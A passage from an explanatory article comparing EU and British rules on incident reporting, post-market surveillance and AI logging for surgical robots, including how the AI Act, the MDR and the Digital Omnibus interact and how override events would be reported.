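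The Omnibus also narrowed what counts as a safety component. Software used only for convenience or user assistance no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. Automatic camera following would still count as a safety component if a failure could push the laparoscope into the bowel, even if the manufacturer described it as a convenience.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed revisions that would make the MDR the primary framework for AI in medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The European Parliament's health committee has since kept most of the proposal but added changes (RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported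 that the full Parliament would vote in December. The Council, which represents the member states, must also agree before the law can change.

### Do the two EU laws duplicate each other?

Manufacturers object that overlapping laws create work without making patients safer. Their association, MedTech Europe, complains in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* that medical technologies still face parallel requirements, and notes that it had recommended the delay to 2028. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo also thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real".

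The objection is weakest for incident reports, because Article 73 applies so narrowly to medical devices that a manufacturer would rarely have to report the same close call under both laws.

The monitoring requirements overlap, since both laws require a plan and continuing analysis of how the product performs. The AI Act lets a manufacturer add its AI monitoring to the device's existing surveillance system, and it allows similar combinations for risk management and quality management. Even with a single plan, a company may still have to prepare more documents and pay for a longer assessment.

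Supporters of the AI Act can reply that device law alone doesn't require AI-specific logs. The MDR requires software to be reliable and perform as intended, and requires manufacturers to collect information after a sale, but it doesn't generally require devices to record their own decisions. A manufacturer could report within 15 days that an arm moved toward the bowel and still have no record of the software's target position for the arm.

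The Omnibus helps settle such disputes because it lets the Commission limit a duty in Articles 9 to 15 or 17 to 25 only where product law provides equal or better protection. That range includes Articles 12 and 19, on logs. The MDR has no equivalent, so the Commission would have little basis for removing them for medical robots. It could more easily justify trimming duplicate risk-management paperwork.

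The reply also has limits, because a vague logging duty doesn't guarantee a useful log, and logs don't protect anyone unless someone reviews them. The simplest way to satisfy both sides would be to add a specific logging requirement to the MDR that covers the intended path and every override. If the reform makes device law the primary framework without adding such a requirement, it could remove the duty to keep logs along with the duplication.

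### Great Britain's surveillance rules

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but it has newer post-market surveillance rules for medical devices. These came into force on June 16, 2025, according to BSI's *Great Britain's Updated Post-Market Surveillance Requirements Now in Force*. They apply in England, Scotland and Wales. Taylor Wessing's *Updated post-market surveillance rules for medical devices in the UK* explains that Northern Ireland continues to follow EU device law.

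The UK Government's *Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* cover devices that manufacturers sell or put into service from the day the rules came into force. Earlier devices stay under the old requirements, so a hospital with two identical robots bought a year apart could have one under each set of rules.

The British definition of a serious incident also includes events that might have led to death or serious harm, and the reporting deadlines are the same 2, 10 and 15 days. But the British definition of an incident is more explicit than the EU's. It includes a design that does not adequately allow the user to operate the device safely and as intended. A close call can therefore count even if no part failed and the software met its specification.

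The rules also protect evidence. After reporting a serious incident, the manufacturer must investigate it and send a final report. It must tell the regulator before altering the device in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Installing new software on the robot before anyone has saved the old version and its logs could well break that rule.

The manufacturer must report a significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents if it considers that the increase could have a significant adverse impact on its risk-benefit analysis. As in the EU, its plan must specify the statistical method. The regulator can require the manufacturer to provide the plan within three working days, so it could check whether the method would hardly ever detect a rise.

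Periodic reports are due every one or two years, depending on the device's class, as in the EU. They go to the approved body, the organization that certifies the device. That body must review every report on a class III or implantable device, but for a class IIb robot it only has to take the reports into account in its routine surveillance. The regulator might never read a report that shows a gradual rise in overrides.

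All these duties fall on manufacturers, while hospitals report through separate channels. In England, National Health Service (NHS) staff record safety events, including those that could have caused harm but did not, in the national Learn from Patient Safety Events system. They can also report a device problem to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) through its Yellow Card scheme. A hospital that wants the robot changed should send a Yellow Card, because it goes to the regulator responsible for the device, whereas the national system mainly helps the NHS learn.

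A hospital's report can create legal duties for the manufacturer. The MHRA, acting for the minister named in the regulations, must record the report. If it notifies the manufacturer, the manufacturer must decide whether the incident was serious and, if it decides it was not, explain why. If the MHRA disagrees with the explanation, the manufacturer must treat the incident as serious.

### Three overrides under the EU and British rules

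If a software fault keeps a camera arm moving after the surgeon switches following off, the manufacturer must report it within 15 days in both the EU and the UK. This applies even if someone stopped the arm in time, because the fault might have led to a serious injury. The 2-day deadline could apply if the same fault threatened many patients and needed prompt action.

In event 0417, the software produced a poor path while working as specified, so under the US rule the robot's manufacturer could argue that nothing malfunctioned. That argument would be weaker in the EU, where inadequate information and use errors caused by ergonomic features both count as incidents. The assistant had never learned that the robot takes no images during a cut, and the screen didn't show the image's age. This incident was probably serious, because a cut into the tumor might have spread cancer.

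In Great Britain the manufacturer would also have to consider whether the design was inadequate for safe use. A robot that can't detect a moving tumor, in an operation where other instruments touch the kidney, seems to fit that description well. The British rules don't include the EU's instruction to report when unsure, but their wording applies more clearly to this case.

Neither law requires a report of a precautionary stop, in which a surgeon rejects a plan that turns out to be safe, provided that the device, its design and its instructions were adequate. The manufacturer should still keep the rejection as user feedback, since many rejections of safe plans could mean that the screen makes safe cuts look dangerous. If reviewers trace a bad plan to a software error, the manufacturer has an incident to assess, even though the arm never moved.

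| Question | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault stopped before serious harm | Manufacturer reports to the national authority within 15 days | Manufacturer reports to the MHRA within 15 days |
| Poor path, software working as specified | Probably the same, and the manufacturer must report if unsure | Probably the same, if the design was inadequate for safe use |
| Precautionary stop, nothing wrong with the device | No report required | No report required |
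| Rise in lesser incidents | Manufacturer reports a statistically significant increase that could change the balance of benefits and risks, with no fixed number of days | Manufacturer reports a significant increase that could adversely affect its risk analysis, with no fixed number of days |
| Hospital's duty to report | None in the MDR, though national law may add one, and the AI Act adds a duty to warn of risks from August 2028 | None in the surveillance rules, with reporting through NHS systems and Yellow Card |
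| Periodic safety report | Every year for classes IIb and III, every two years for IIa | Every year for classes IIb and III, every two years for IIa |
| Automatic AI logs | From August 2, 2028, with an exemption for most unchanged older designs | No specific requirement |
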